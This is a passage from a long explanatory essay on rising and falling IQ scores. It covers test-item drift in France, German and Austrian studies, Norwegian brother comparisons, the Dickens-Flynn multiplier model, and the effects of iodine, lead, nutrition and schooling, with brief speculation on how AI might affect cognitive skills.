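In 2015 Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn reported that French IQ had fallen by 3.8 points between 1999 and 2008–9. Their sample, described by Thompson (2015) on a psychology blog, was 79 adults aged 30 to 63 who had taken both the older and newer French editions of the WAIS. These adults scored lower on the older test than its norms predicted, and Dutton and Lynn argued that the decline had a biological cause.

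Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021) reanalysed the same data by subtest in *No negative Flynn effect in France*. Scores had declined significantly only on the subtests that mainly test cultural knowledge. They found the same pattern in a second sample, where scores on the other subtests were constant. In the five subtests that had declined, about a quarter of the questions were significantly harder for the recent sample than for people of equal ability in the original sample. The more a subtest depended on cultural knowledge, the more its scores had dropped, with a correlation of 0.95.

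A biological decline would not easily explain why scores fell on general knowledge but not on puzzles. A simpler explanation is that a test written in the 1990s covers things that people knew in the 1990s. It can detect what later cohorts no longer know but not what they have learned instead, so the comparison is biased against younger people even if they know just as much.

Item drift can also hide a gain. RiotIQ's *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* summarises a later study of the questions shared by the 1989, 1999 and 2009 French editions. Over half of these questions had changed in difficulty or some other property. Verbal questions tended to become harder, while two kinds of visual puzzle became easier. Most shifts were small, but together they had masked a rise in French scores between 1989 and 2009.

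The French losses were uneven. About three-quarters of the questions in the declining subtests had not become significantly harder for people of equal ability, which suggests that particular pieces of knowledge had become less common. If people were reading less and learning fewer words of every kind, one would expect nearly all the words to have become harder. In that case, there would be a strong objection that people who know fewer of the words on a vocabulary test have a smaller vocabulary, whatever statistical correction is applied.

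### A German decline that passed the check

Some falls in scores remain after researchers check whether the questions still measure the same thing. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, used a reasoning test that German pupils took alongside PISA, the international school survey. Three representative samples of 15-year-olds, 19,474 pupils in all, took it in 2012, 2018 and 2022. Each of the 16 questions shows a sequence of three geometric figures, and the pupil must choose the next two correctly to earn the mark.

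Scores fell by 4.7 to 5.2 IQ points a decade, depending on the method. The questions met even the strictest version of the invariance check. The added restrictions lowered the fit only from 0.968 to 0.964, on an index where 1 means perfect fit. So the fall didn't come from a few puzzles becoming outdated. Scores also fell in fluid reasoning, where the twentieth-century gains had been largest and where the tests use abstract figures, which should become outdated more slowly than words.

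This is probably the best evidence of a recent decline that outdated questions can't explain. But most of the decline coincides with a change in the test's format. Pupils took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022. Scores dropped by roughly 4 to 5 points between 2012 and 2018, and by only about 1 point between 2018 and 2022.

The invariance check only partly rules out the format as a cause, contrary to what Oberleiter and colleagues argue. It would detect a format that made some puzzles harder than others. But if working on a screen made every puzzle harder to a similar degree, the model would record a fall in ability, because lower ability would produce the same pattern of results. Pupils have nothing personal at stake in a PISA session, and if those in 2018 tried less hard throughout, the check would not detect it. It also doesn't account for changes in who attended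 German schools.

Even if pupils did get worse at these puzzles, the study can't show whether their reasoning declined in general or only their skill with figures, because it used one kind of task. The researchers suggest that figure reasoning may have become less useful in modern life.

### Higher scores and weaker correlations in Austria

Austrian researchers have looked at the positive correlations between subtests, which psychologists call the positive manifold. The general factor summarises these correlations, so if they weaken, it accounts for less of the differences between people's scores.

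*Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) analyses the representative Austrian samples mentioned earlier, 1,267 people tested in 2005 and 2024. Scores rose on every comparable subtest, and the gains were largest among weak scorers. Over the same period, the share of variation that a single factor could explain fell by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

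In the Austrian result, "decreasing g" means that abilities became less closely correlated. This could happen even if everyone in the country got better at everything, so it is not the same as decreasing intelligence. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, explain the idea with a decathlon. Good athletes tend to do well in all ten events. If each athlete starts to specialise, one in the high jump and another in the shot put, total points may rise for a while, but a good jump will predict a good throw less well. Further training in a favourite event eventually brings smaller gains, until the points lost in neglected events outweigh them. The total then falls, although the athletes have specialised rather than got worse.

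On this account, a single long process of specialisation could have made IQ scores rise and then fall. The evidence for it is mixed. Andrzejewski and colleagues compared 1,392 Austrians tested around 2005, 2011 and 2018, and found that the single factor's share of the variation fell from 90.8% to 90.1% and then to 89.2%, a decline small enough to be due to chance. Oberleiter and colleagues found no meaningful change in the correlations for the Austrian pilots and air traffic controllers described earlier.

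*Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* is a much larger study, covering 128,610 people over 50 in 22 European countries between 2005 and 2022. Scores for recalling words, naming animals and simple arithmetic rose by 0.9 to 4.0 points a decade, while the correlations between these tasks grew slightly stronger, which is, if anything, evidence against specialisation. Specialisation might still be happening among younger people. The paper cites earlier studies that found weakening correlations among French children and in Italian school data.

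The size of the Austrian gains also calls for caution. Between 2011 and 2018, overall scores in Andrzejewski and colleagues' data rose by more than 14 points a decade, about five times the historical average. People who had at least qualified for university made up 34% of the 2005 sample and 58% of the 2018 sample. Some of that increase reflects a real expansion of education, but much of it may reflect who volunteered. An invariance check can't correct for a difference in who volunteered, because the questions can work equally well for everyone even if one sample contains more people who are good at them.

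### Flynn's explanation and the dispute over what counts

Flynn questioned what the gains meant in 1987, long before most of these studies. According to Wikipedia, he argued that IQ tests measure only a minor kind of "abstract problem-solving ability" with little practical importance. He reasoned that if whole populations had really become so much more intelligent, a cultural renaissance should have followed, and he saw no sign of one.

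Flynn later took the gains more seriously and explained them as a change in mental habits. His best-known example asks what dogs and rabbits have in common. He thought people around 1900 would have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a modern child says that both are mammals. The earlier answer is sensible for someone who hunts, but classification is what earns credit on an IQ test. Flynn said that schooling and modern work had taught people to put on "scientific spectacles", meaning that they sort things into abstract categories and apply logic to cases they have never met.

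Raven's matrices are figure puzzles that have shown some of the largest score gains. In an easy puzzle, the same shape recurs in every row, so a person can match shapes by how they look. In a hard one, the rows may share no shapes, and the person has to match figures by their roles, such as being the odd one out in a row, which can't be identified from a figure alone. Fox and Mitchum (2013) predicted that if later generations had learned to look for abstract roles, their advantage would depend on how much a puzzle required doing so. Archived answers from different cohorts fitted the prediction.

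Flynn's account fits well with the failed invariance checks, because a habit of abstract classification should help a lot with figure puzzles and hardly at all with mental arithmetic. Norwegian scores moved in roughly this way before 1993. His account also implies that people changed, not only the tests.

Specialists disagree about how much such a change matters. The psychologist Russell Warne, writing for RiotIQ (2025), argues that society trained people in the particular tasks that IQ tests contain, while their core intelligence stayed the same. If IQ scores are mainly useful as a measure of general ability, such gains are close to worthless, like those of a pupil who has practised last year's exam paper.

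The reply is that people use specific skills all the time. A nurse who works out a dose in her head needs to have learned arithmetic, however high her general factor is. Economists make a related case in a column for CEPR, a European research network. The average Swedish man born in 1975 scored 4.4 percentile points higher in logical reasoning at enlistment than the average man born in 1962 (roughly 1.7 IQ points). The economists attribute the rise to economic incentives. If employers pay more for reasoning, families and schools have reason to develop it, and a skill that earns money has practical value whatever happened to the general factor.

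Invariance checks can't show whether changes in scores affect what people go on to achieve, because they examine only the structure of the scores. Given their results, the IQ record is good evidence that a changed environment can raise or lower particular skills across a whole population within a generation, but much weaker evidence that one has raised or lowered general reasoning ability. The Norwegian conscripts are a fair precedent for predicting that chatbots will erode a practised skill such as mental arithmetic, but not for predicting that chatbots will make people worse at thinking in general.

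### How to read a future fall

If a country's conscripts scored 3 points lower in 2035 than in 2025 on the three-part test from the worked example, the cause could be a fall of about 0.23 SD in general ability, which would lower scores by 0.18 SD on figures and by 0.16 SD each on words and sums. It could also be a fall of 0.5 SD on sums alone, because hardly anyone still calculated without an assistant. The total would be the same in both cases, and newspapers would probably report both as a 3-point drop in intelligence since the arrival of AI.

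Separate scores for each subtest would let researchers tell these cases apart. If only arithmetic scores had fallen, researchers could check which questions people were getting wrong more often. Losses on just a few old-fashioned questions, such as problems about writing cheques, would suggest that the test needed updating. If scores had fallen on all the arithmetic questions, that would suggest people had stopped practising, like the children in Sternberg's example who are rusty at long division. Researchers could then give some of the conscripts a few weeks of practice to see how quickly the skill came back.

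His larger claim, that people will lose the ability to think for themselves, instead predicts lower scores on unfamiliar problems and losses on every subtest roughly in proportion to its loading. Even that pattern would need checking, because conscripts who had stopped trying would produce a similar one.

Norway is well placed to check whether its military's test keeps measuring the same thing. The armed forces moved the test to computers in 2011, and Helland-Riise and colleagues note that answers to individual questions have been available since then, which provides more than ten years of data from before ChatGPT. But the armed forces now test only 18,000 to 25,000 of the 55,000 to 60,000 people in each cohort, and they choose them partly for their health, fitness and motivation.

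## Family studies of brothers and twins

A country's average IQ can fall because its mix of families changes, even if its tests work perfectly and people's abilities develop just as they did before. Similarly, a change in who visited the American website described earlier could have lowered its average score. A fall of this kind would be a poor precedent for AI, which may change how people grow up and work but doesn't change which families they are born into.

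### Fertility, migration and family size

Wahlkrantz and Melin write that Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn, who proposed a biological cause for the supposed French decline, also think fertility explains why Finnish conscripts' scores fell after 1997. On this account, parents with lower scores have more children and pass on genes that lower scores. Supporters call this "dysgenic", a word from the eugenics movement. The Norwegian economist Bratsberg explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019) that they suppose better schooling, food and health care hid a genetic decline until those improvements ran out.

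Fertility works slowly. The change it makes in one generation is roughly

change in IQ = heritability × correlation × 15 × (SD of family size / average family size).

Norwegian scores fell by nearly 3 points in 14 years. Suppose that heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences, is 0.6, the correlation between parents' IQ and how many children they have is −0.1, and the standard deviation of family size is half the average. Average IQ would then fall by 0.45 points a generation, or about 0.2 points in 14 years. Even a perfect negative correlation would lower the average by only about 2 points in that time.

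Migration can change average scores faster. If newcomers average 10 points lower on a test in an unfamiliar language, and their share of each cohort rises by 10 percentage points, the overall average falls by 1 point. Wahlkrantz and Melin cite a study in which Storsve and colleagues reject immigration as the cause of the fall in Norwegian scores.

A change in the mix of family sizes can also raise average scores. Sundet (2014), in *The Flynn Effect in Families*, grouped Norwegian conscripts by the number of children in their family. Among men born in 1938–1940, only children averaged 105.3 on the 1954 norms, while men from families with six or more children averaged 96.3. Sundet estimates that the decline in large families explains about 20% of the gain between those men and the ones born in the early 1950s, and almost none of the later changes. By the 1983–1985 cohorts, the gap had shrunk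 from 9 points to less than 4, so changes in family size can now explain less of any change in average scores.

### Why brothers can test these explanations

Full brothers each get a random half of each parent's genes, so younger brothers don't get better genes when scores are rising or worse ones when scores are falling. If only the mix of families is changing, the scores of brothers born eight years apart should differ no more than those of brothers born two years apart. If something in the environment is lowering scores year by year, the younger brother has been exposed to more of it, and the difference should grow with the age gap.

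Birth order complicates the comparison. Black, Devereux and Salvanes found that Norwegian first-borns score about 3 points higher than second-borns on average. The size of this gap depends partly on the national trend, because the second-born also belongs to a later cohort. In the data that Sundet describes, the gap was 1.5 points when scores were rising, about 2 when they were flat and 2.7 when they were falling. To separate the two influences, researchers treat each score as a sum:

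score = family average + birth-order effect + birth-year effect + chance.

When researchers subtract the elder brother's score from the younger's, the family average cancels out. Suppose second-borns score 2 points lower because of birth order, and scores are falling by 0.2 points a year. Younger brothers will then score 2.4 points lower if they were born two years after their elder brothers, and 3.6 points lower if they were born eight years after. Dividing the extra 1.2 points by the extra six years gives the trend of 0.2 points a year. If researchers ignored birth order, they would attribute the whole difference between brothers to the passage of time.

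Sundet and his colleagues had made such a comparison in 2010, using a register with about 330,000 pairs of brothers born between 1950 and 1985. The table shows the trends among all conscripts and among brothers, in IQ points.

| Birth years | Change in the average per birth year | Change in the younger brother's relative score per year of age gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1956 | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| 1960–1965 | About 0 | About 0 |
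| 1976–1983 | −0.18 | −0.19 |

The spacing of births alone probably doesn't explain these results. If a long gap itself helped or harmed the younger child, it should do so in the same direction in every period, but the difference between brothers changed direction when the national trend did. The results also count against the theory that the century's gains came from less marriage between relatives. Inbreeding can lower IQ, but parents are equally related to each other when they have their first son and their last, so a decline in inbreeding can't explain why younger brothers gained on older ones.

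### Norwegian brothers born from 1962 to 1991

Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Røgeberg extended the comparison to later cohorts, which cover more of the fall. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), they linked conscription scores for the large majority of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 to records of their parents and siblings. According to the magazine *Reason*, they included only men born in Norway to two Norwegian-born parents, so a rising share of immigrants can't explain their result.

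The average score in their data was 99.5 for men born in 1962 and 102.3 for men born in 1975. It then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989 and recovered to 99.7 for those born in 1991. So scores rose by about 2.2 points a decade and later fell by about 2.1.

Norwegian IQ scores fell 2.9 points from the highest cohort to the lowest. People often describe this fall as "seven points per generation" and mistakenly conclude that Norwegians have already lost seven points. A fall of 2.1 points a decade would total a little over 6 points in thirty years, and a slightly steeper rate would give 7. But the data cover only sixteen years after the peak, and scores weren't falling in the last two.

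Other long-run rates in the press need the same check. In its report on the Norwegian study, Medical Xpress (2018) said a British team had found falls of 2.5 to 4.3 points a decade since about the end of the Second World War. Over seven decades, the fall would total between 17 and 30 points, which is very hard to reconcile with the gains in most of the studies described earlier.

Bratsberg and Røgeberg first measured the trend across families by averaging the scores of first-born sons in each birth year, which keeps birth order constant. The average rose up to the 1975 cohort and then fell about as clearly.

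They then estimated the trend within families in two ways. The first used all the available scores and allowed for birth order, birth year and a fixed average for each family, much like the sum above. The estimated scores rose until around 1975 and then fell, as the national averages do, but the fall was substantially smaller than the one across families. If the analysis had stopped there, a critic could have attributed the difference to the changing mix of families.

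The other analysis used families whose first two children were both boys, and it made three further adjustments. One was for regression to the mean. A boy with a top score has usually been lucky in his teachers and friends as well as his parents, and his brother will share only some of that luck. Another adjustment allowed the effect of birth order to change over the years, since younger sons may, for instance, have become more likely to finish high school.

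The remaining adjustment was for missing scores. More men had no score towards the end of the period, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. They would probably have scored low too, so the published averages understate the decline. After all three adjustments, the trends within and across families matched.

The full size of the fall therefore depends on the more elaborate analysis, but the direction of the trend and the turning point don't. Sundet's simpler comparison, which didn't use these adjustments, makes the result more believable because the declines were nearly the same size among brothers as among all conscripts. But the two studies draw on much the same military records, so they aren't independent.

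Researchers can also use the records to examine fertility directly. Bratsberg reports that men with low scores or little education had fewer children than other men, and that women with less education did not have more children than other women. Sundet, who had scores for more than 100,000 fathers of conscripts, found a correlation of about 0.02 between a father's IQ and the number of children in the family. That is close to zero, and the fertility argument requires a negative correlation.

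### Half-brothers, and American siblings who show no trend

Some critics have suggested that the younger brother in such studies is often a half-brother. If mothers who separate tend to have later children with lower-scoring men, genes could produce a decline within families. According to Bratsberg, the 2018 study compared siblings with the same mother and father. Sundet's pairs shared a mother, but he found that excluding those with different fathers made little difference. For the critics' account to explain the national decline, low-scoring men would also need to have had more than their share of children overall, and Norwegian records show that they didn't.

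American data seem at first to contradict the Norwegian result. A long-running survey of women born between 1957 and 1964 also tested their children, and researchers found that children born later did better at mathematics. Cremieux reanalysed the scores in *The Other Type of Flynn Effect*. When he compared siblings, the gain in mathematics over the period shrank from 0.83 SD to 0.06 SD, and the gain in word reading shrank from 0.71 SD to 0.02 SD. Wänström, O'Keefe and colleagues (2023), in *It Runs in the Family*, likewise found higher scores and faster development in families whose first child was born later.

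The likely reason is that every mother in the survey belongs to one generation. Children born in 1980 had very young mothers, while those born in 2000 had mothers who had waited to have children, and such women tend to be better educated and to score higher themselves. The later children did better largely because they came from different families. The American result shows that comparing siblings can reveal a change in the mix of families, but it doesn't show that the national rise was an illusion, because this effect wouldn't appear in a survey that drew a fresh sample of the whole population each time.

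Even the American result is uncertain, because it depends on whether birth order is included. Cremieux left it out because birth order and birth year are so closely correlated within these families (0.84). When he included it, the slope changed from −0.07 SD to +0.21 SD, with borderline statistical significance. He warns that this estimate is fragile because the sample is too small to separate the two effects. Norway's registers are large enough to separate them.

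Cremieux also suspects that a changing mix of pupils explains the German fall in figure reasoning. The German study didn't compare siblings, so the Norwegian evidence can't rule out this explanation for Germany. The Norwegian evidence also doesn't directly test Dutton and Lynn's claim about Finland, although fertility would have to lower scores there far faster than the arithmetic above allows.

### What "environmental" covers

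The evidence from brothers makes it very likely that the causes of the Norwegian fall were environmental. Here, "environmental" means any non-genetic influence that changed over time and so affected brothers born in different years differently. It could be schools, screens, diet or work, but also the ageing of the test, because a younger brother faces an older word list. Sundet notes that the arithmetic test switched to multiple choice in the early 1990s, close to when men born in 1975 would have taken it. Comparing brothers can't distinguish the effect of a change in the test from a change in ability.

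The comparison also counts against environmental explanations that apply only between families. For example, if scores had fallen because a larger share of children were growing up in poor households, while conditions within each household stayed the same, brothers would not have shown the fall.

Bratsberg writes that the analysis doesn't identify the environmental causes, and Røgeberg said in Science Norway that "we don't know what these factors are." One clue in Sundet's data is that among men born in 1976–1983 from families of up to three children, the younger brother lost about 0.26 points for each year of age gap, while in larger families he lost almost nothing. An explanation based on something that affected all young Norwegians equally, such as a new school curriculum, would have to account for that difference.

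### The puzzle from twin studies

Twin studies seem to leave little room for an environmental cause of such large changes. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any extra similarity between identical twins must come from genes. The standard estimate is

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins).

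Correlations of 0.85 and 0.475 give a heritability of 0.75, which is in line with research on adults. Dickens (2007) notes in *What is g?* that most studies attribute 20% to 40% of the variation in adult ability to environmental influences that siblings don't share, and almost none to their shared family environment.

*Beyond additive genetic effects* compares the national school-test scores of 936,708 Norwegians with those of their relatives. It finds that genes whose effects add up, together with people's tendency to marry partners like themselves, can't fully explain the pattern of resemblance among relatives. Still, the puzzle remains even if we accept the high estimates.

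*Heritability estimates versus large environmental effects* (2001), by the economist William Dickens and James Flynn, takes up a calculation by the psychologist Arthur Jensen. In its general form, the calculation starts from how much environments differ within one generation. If heritability is 0.75, environment accounts for a quarter of the variance in IQ. Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), so the SD of environmental effects is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5, times the IQ scale's SD of 15, which is 7.5 points. To raise the average by 30 points, roughly the gain of the past century, the average environment would have to improve by 4 of these SDs. The typical person today would need an upbringing that only about one person in 30,000 had at the start of that period. That seems absurd, yet scores did rise, and much too fast for genes to have caused it.

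### How a small influence can grow

Dickens and Flynn answer that ability and environment affect each other. Dickens illustrates this with basketball. A child who is slightly taller than others plays a little better, enjoys the game more, and so plays more often. Practice makes the child better still, perhaps good enough to join a team with a coach. By adulthood the difference in skill is large, although it began with an inch of height. A keen neighbour could start the same process, but that advantage tends to fade if the neighbour moves away, whereas genes stay with a person for life.

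A simplified version of the model needs two equations:

M = G + E

E = bM + c × (average M) + e.

M is a person's measured ability, G is the direct contribution of genes, and E is the contribution of the environment, all in IQ points above or below a starting average. The number b is how much a person's own ability improves their environment, as when a quick pupil gets harder books. The number c is how much other people's ability improves it, as when clever colleagues make conversation more demanding. The term e covers everything else, such as a new school or a keen neighbour.

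Putting the second equation into the first gives

M = G + bM + c × (average M) + e.

Moving bM to the left and dividing by 1 − b gives

M = (G + c × (average M) + e) / (1 − b).

If e rises by 1 point for one person, the population average hardly moves, so that person's ability rises by 1/(1 − b) points. With b = 0.5, the multiplier is 2. The first point improves the person's environment by half a point, which raises ability again and so improves the environment by another quarter of a point, and so on, for a total gain in ability of 2 points.

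If e rises by 1 point for everyone, the average moves too. Taking the average of every term gives

average M = (average G + average e) / (1 − b − c).

The multiplier is now 1/(1 − b − c), or 5 when b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. Each round of feedback adds 80% as much as the one before, because people respond to everyone else's improvement as well as their own. The sum b + c has to stay below 1, or ability would grow without limit.

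The 30-point gain now needs a direct improvement of only 6 points, provided the improvement lasts and everyone shares it. Those 6 points equal 0.8 of the standard deviation in Jensen's calculation. The typical person today would need a better upbringing than about four in five people had when the gain began.

The model can also produce high heritability. Suppose the direct effects of genes have an SD of 6.5 points. They last for life, so the feedback doubles them to 13. Suppose most differences in people's environments, with an SD of 7.5, don't last long enough for feedback to build up. The variance of ability is then 13² + 7.5² = 225, which gives the usual SD of 15, and genes account for 169 of the 225, or 75%. A twin study would give a heritability of 0.75, even though the direct effects of genes were smaller than those of the environment, because it would count as genetic all the practice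 and coaching that genes had led people into. Sauce and Matzel (2018) make the same general point in *The Paradox of Intelligence*, that standard measures of heritability miss much of this interplay and so inflate the estimated effect of genes.

On this view, Jensen's calculation is wrong because it uses temporary differences between people of one generation to judge the effect a lasting difference between generations could have.

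Dickens later extended the model to several abilities, which could help explain the uneven gains that made researchers doubt the IQ record. People who are good at any mental skill tend to end up in demanding courses and jobs, where they practise all the others. This alone could make abilities correlate and produce a general factor, without a single physical cause in the brain. If a whole population spent more time on demanding work, its largest gains would come on the subtests that load most heavily on the general factor. If the work changed, the gains could follow a different pattern. In Dickens's analogy, longer basketball games would improve players' endurance far more than their shooting, but would still make them better players, especially in the longer games.

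### Criticisms and replies

Rowe and Rodgers (2002), in *Expanding variance and the case of historical changes in IQ means*, objected that models of this type usually imply large changes in the spread of scores, whereas the average rose without much change in spread. In the simplified model, a lasting influence that adds the same amount to everyone leaves the spread unchanged. But if the rise came from stronger feedback, with b going from 0.5 to 0.6, the individual multiplier would go from 2 to 2.5, and the SD in the example would widen from 15 to about 18. Dickens and Flynn answered that the match between people's ability and their environment had not become much closer, so the spread needn't have grown. This answers the objection, but it also means that a stronger b can't explain much of the twentieth-century rise. Dickens and Flynn also rejected John Loehlin's argument that the model works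 badly if IQ persists strongly from year to year, because they said IQ doesn't persist strongly enough.

Michael Mingroni, who favoured the inbreeding theory, complained that the social multiplier was too vague to measure, was circular, and couldn't show whether IQ would rise or fall. Dickens (2009), in *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)*, replied that economists already estimate such network effects and that scientists routinely solve equations in which two things cause each other. He agreed that the multiplier couldn't show the direction of change, but said it was never meant to, because the outside influence that starts the process determines the direction.

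Dickens thought the best criticism was that height, head size and short-sightedness had increased along with IQ, which suggests a common biological cause. He answered that Americans stopped getting taller around 1952 while their IQ scores kept rising. In Norway, height increased mostly among the tall, while IQ rose mostly among low scorers.

De Kort, Dolan and colleagues (2014), in *Can GE-Covariance Originating in Phenotype to Environment Transmission Account for the Flynn Effect?*, made some progress on measuring the feedback. They used full IQ scores from 562 pairs of Dutch twins tested up to four times between the ages of about 5 and 12. A child who scored 10 points higher at one age had an environment worth an estimated 3.9 points more at the next. In the simplified model, this would make b about 0.39 and the individual multiplier about 1.6. In a standard analysis, genes accounted for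 54% of the variation in scores at age 12. When the model included feedback, the direct effect of genes accounted for 21%, and the matching of children to environments accounted for the other 33%.

The evidence for feedback is suggestive, since the model without it fitted the same twins almost as well. De Kort and colleagues calculated that feedback could amplify an environmental improvement by a factor of 1.57, or 1.7 for nonverbal IQ. These figures compare the estimated feedback with feedback a quarter as strong, a starting point they chose arbitrarily. The figures therefore apply to a society in which feedback has become four times as strong, and Rowe and Rodgers would expect the spread of scores to widen in such a society.

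The Dutch study leaves out the social multiplier, which produces most of the effect in the example. The result is very sensitive to the social multiplier's strength. With b at 0.5, the multiplier for a shared change is 2.5 if c is 0.1, 5 if c is 0.3, and 10 if c is 0.4. Dickens and Flynn showed that large environmental effects are compatible with high heritability, but this doesn't establish that the multiplier was 5, or any other particular size, in the twentieth century.

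### Putting AI into the model

In the model, AI would be another outside influence that reaches nearly everyone. If it directly lowered people's unaided ability by 1 point, for instance by doing work that used to give them practice, multipliers like those in the example would eventually turn this into a loss of 5 points. They would also turn a direct gain of 1 point, perhaps from good AI tutoring, into a gain of 5. The model doesn't predict whether AI will raise or lower ability, or whether the direct effect will be 1 point, a tenth of a point or nothing.

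The full effect would also take time. With these values, the change would have reached only 2.4 points after two rounds of feedback, and a round has no set length in the model, so it could take months or years. A short trial that gave a chatbot to a few hundred students would measure something close to the direct effect, since everyone around them would be living as before. A small result in such a trial could still be compatible with a much larger change across a population, but only if the influence lasted and the multipliers were large.

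AI might also change the feedback. If quick pupils use an AI tutor to go further while others ignore it, as many students ignored Khanmigo, ability will matter more to the environment a person gets, and b will rise. The gap between strong and weak pupils might then change more than the average. A tutor that helped every child equally could lower b. If people ask a chatbot instead of a colleague, other people's ability may matter less to them, which would lower c and shrink the social multiplier. Even good estimates of the twentieth-century multipliers might therefore be wrong for a population that uses AI every day.

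## Studies of health, schooling and work

Comparing brothers can't identify which part of the environment raised and then lowered Norwegian scores. Researchers usually propose better health, more schooling or more demanding work. To explain the record, a cause must affect test scores, and it must have changed by enough, in the right years, to produce the rise or the fall. Showing that something affects scores is much easier than showing that its timing fits.

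### Iodine and lead

A fetus's brain needs thyroid hormones to develop, and the mother's body can't make them without iodine. Some inland soils contain very little iodine, so before the 1920s many people in the American interior got too little. Salt companies began adding it to salt in 1924, and the practice spread quickly. In *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017) treated this as a natural experiment, a change people did not choose that researchers can use to isolate a cause.

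During the First World War, army doctors recorded which recruits had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, and their records show which areas lacked iodine. The researchers compared men from these areas with men from elsewhere, born before and after 1924, who enlisted in the Second World War. They didn't have the men's test scores, but the army sent more of its high scorers to the Air Forces, so they used a posting there as a stand-in for a high score. They estimate that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population, which averages 3.75 points across everyone (0.25 × 15).

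This equals a little more than a decade of the American rise, and about a quarter of the 13.8 points that Flynn found between 1932 and 1978. The exact size is uncertain because the researchers had to infer scores from postings. Iodine can't explain why scores kept rising among people born long after 1924, because their mothers already had iodised salt.

Lead harms children's brains, and its effect on scores is well documented. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* pools seven studies that followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy to between ages 5 and 10. Children with 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored 6.9 points lower than children with 2.4 micrograms, after adjustment for other differences between them. More than half of the loss came between 2.4 and 10 micrograms. The figures follow the curve

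difference in IQ = 2.7 × ln(higher lead level / lower lead level),

where ln is the natural logarithm. On this curve, every doubling of lead costs about 1.9 points.

Much of this lead came from petrol. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. It dates the peak of lead in the air to between 1960 and 1974. American scores were therefore rising by 3 points a decade while exposure was increasing, so lead must have been slowing the rise.

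After that peak, falling lead exposure could have raised scores a great deal. National surveys put the average blood lead level of American children under six at about 15 micrograms per deciliter in the late 1970s and about 2 by 2000. The curve implies that a drop from 15 to 2.4 would alone add 5 IQ points, while a rise of 3 points a decade would have added 6 points in total over that time. Either the curve overstates the effect, perhaps because children exposed to lead have other disadvantages that the researchers couldn't fully measure, or everything else contributed surprisingly little in those years. Lead doesn't explain the Norwegian fall, because exposure was dropping in western Europe while men born after 1975 were growing up.

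### Nutrition, infection and why health gains level off

Nutrition and infection are harder to assess, because few countries changed them as abruptly as the United States iodized its salt. Andrzejewski and colleagues list better nutrition around the time of birth and access to medical care among the most frequently cited causes of the rise. Richard Lynn, co-author of the mistaken report of a French decline, supported the nutrition theory with data showing that babies' developmental scores had risen about as fast as older children's IQs. Schooling could not have caused the babies' gains. But these scores are mostly based on milestones such as sitting up and first words, which are weak predictors of later IQ.

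A wartime famine provides evidence against a large effect of food before birth on test scores. In the winter of 1944–45, a German blockade starved the cities of the western Netherlands. Zena Stein and colleagues (1972) looked up the military test scores of Dutchmen whose mothers had been pregnant there during the famine. At 19, these men did as well as others their age. But the famine lasted only months and the survivors ate adequately afterwards, so the result doesn't rule out harm from years of poor food in childhood.

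Such harm is more likely in poorer countries. *Differences and secular trends in childhood IQ trajectories in Guatemala City* finds that children who were tall for their age, a sign of good early nutrition, had higher IQs. The link was strongest among shorter-than-average pupils and in poorer schools. Scores at age 11 rose by about 1.4 points a decade, but the gap between taller and shorter children stayed the same.

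Some of nutrition's apparent effect may come through schooling, because well-fed children may be more likely to stay at school. *Early-life stature, preschool cognitive development, schooling attainment, and cognitive functioning in adulthood* followed people in Brazil, Guatemala, the Philippines and South Africa. When the researchers allowed for schooling, the link between early height and adult IQ weakened and stayed statistically significant in only three of eight groups.

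Infection may lower IQ by diverting energy and nutrients from a child's growth. Christopher Eppig and colleagues (2010) found lower average IQs in countries with more infectious disease. Those countries also tend to be poorer and have fewer schools, and national IQ figures are often unreliable, so comparing countries can't show how much of the difference infection causes.

All these health gains have a limit. Ending a deficiency raises the average score by the share of people who have it multiplied by what each of them gains. Once nobody lacks iodine and children have almost no lead in their blood, further progress on either adds little or nothing, and average scores plateau.

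Health could directly explain falling scores only if a health problem had returned. Norwegian children in the 1980s would have to have been hungrier, sicker or more exposed to poisons than children in the 1970s, and nothing in these studies suggests that they were. Andrzejewski and colleagues likewise think that diminishing returns could explain stagnation but that the causes of a reversal are less clear. Health could have contributed indirectly if improvements had hidden a decline from some other cause and then stopped, but that other cause would still be unknown.

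### How much a year of school adds

People with more schooling have higher IQs, partly because children with higher IQs stay at school longer. To separate this from any effect of schooling on IQ, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. They included only studies that used one of the three methods in the table.

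| What researchers compared | Average age at the later test | IQ points per extra year of education |
|---|---|---|
| People with different amounts of education, allowing for an earlier test score | 63 | 1.20 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in education policy | 48 | 2.06 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 10 | 5.23 |

All three estimates are clearly above zero, and remain so after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished, which puts them at 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2 points. They differ because each method has a different weakness.

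Adjusting for an earlier score works only if that score measures ability well. Suppose two groups of children average 110 at age 11, but the group that later goes to university was slightly unlucky on the day and the other slightly lucky. The university group will score higher at 60 even if university did not raise their ability. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that errors of this kind inflate the figure of 1.20 and raises the possibility that higher education has no effect.

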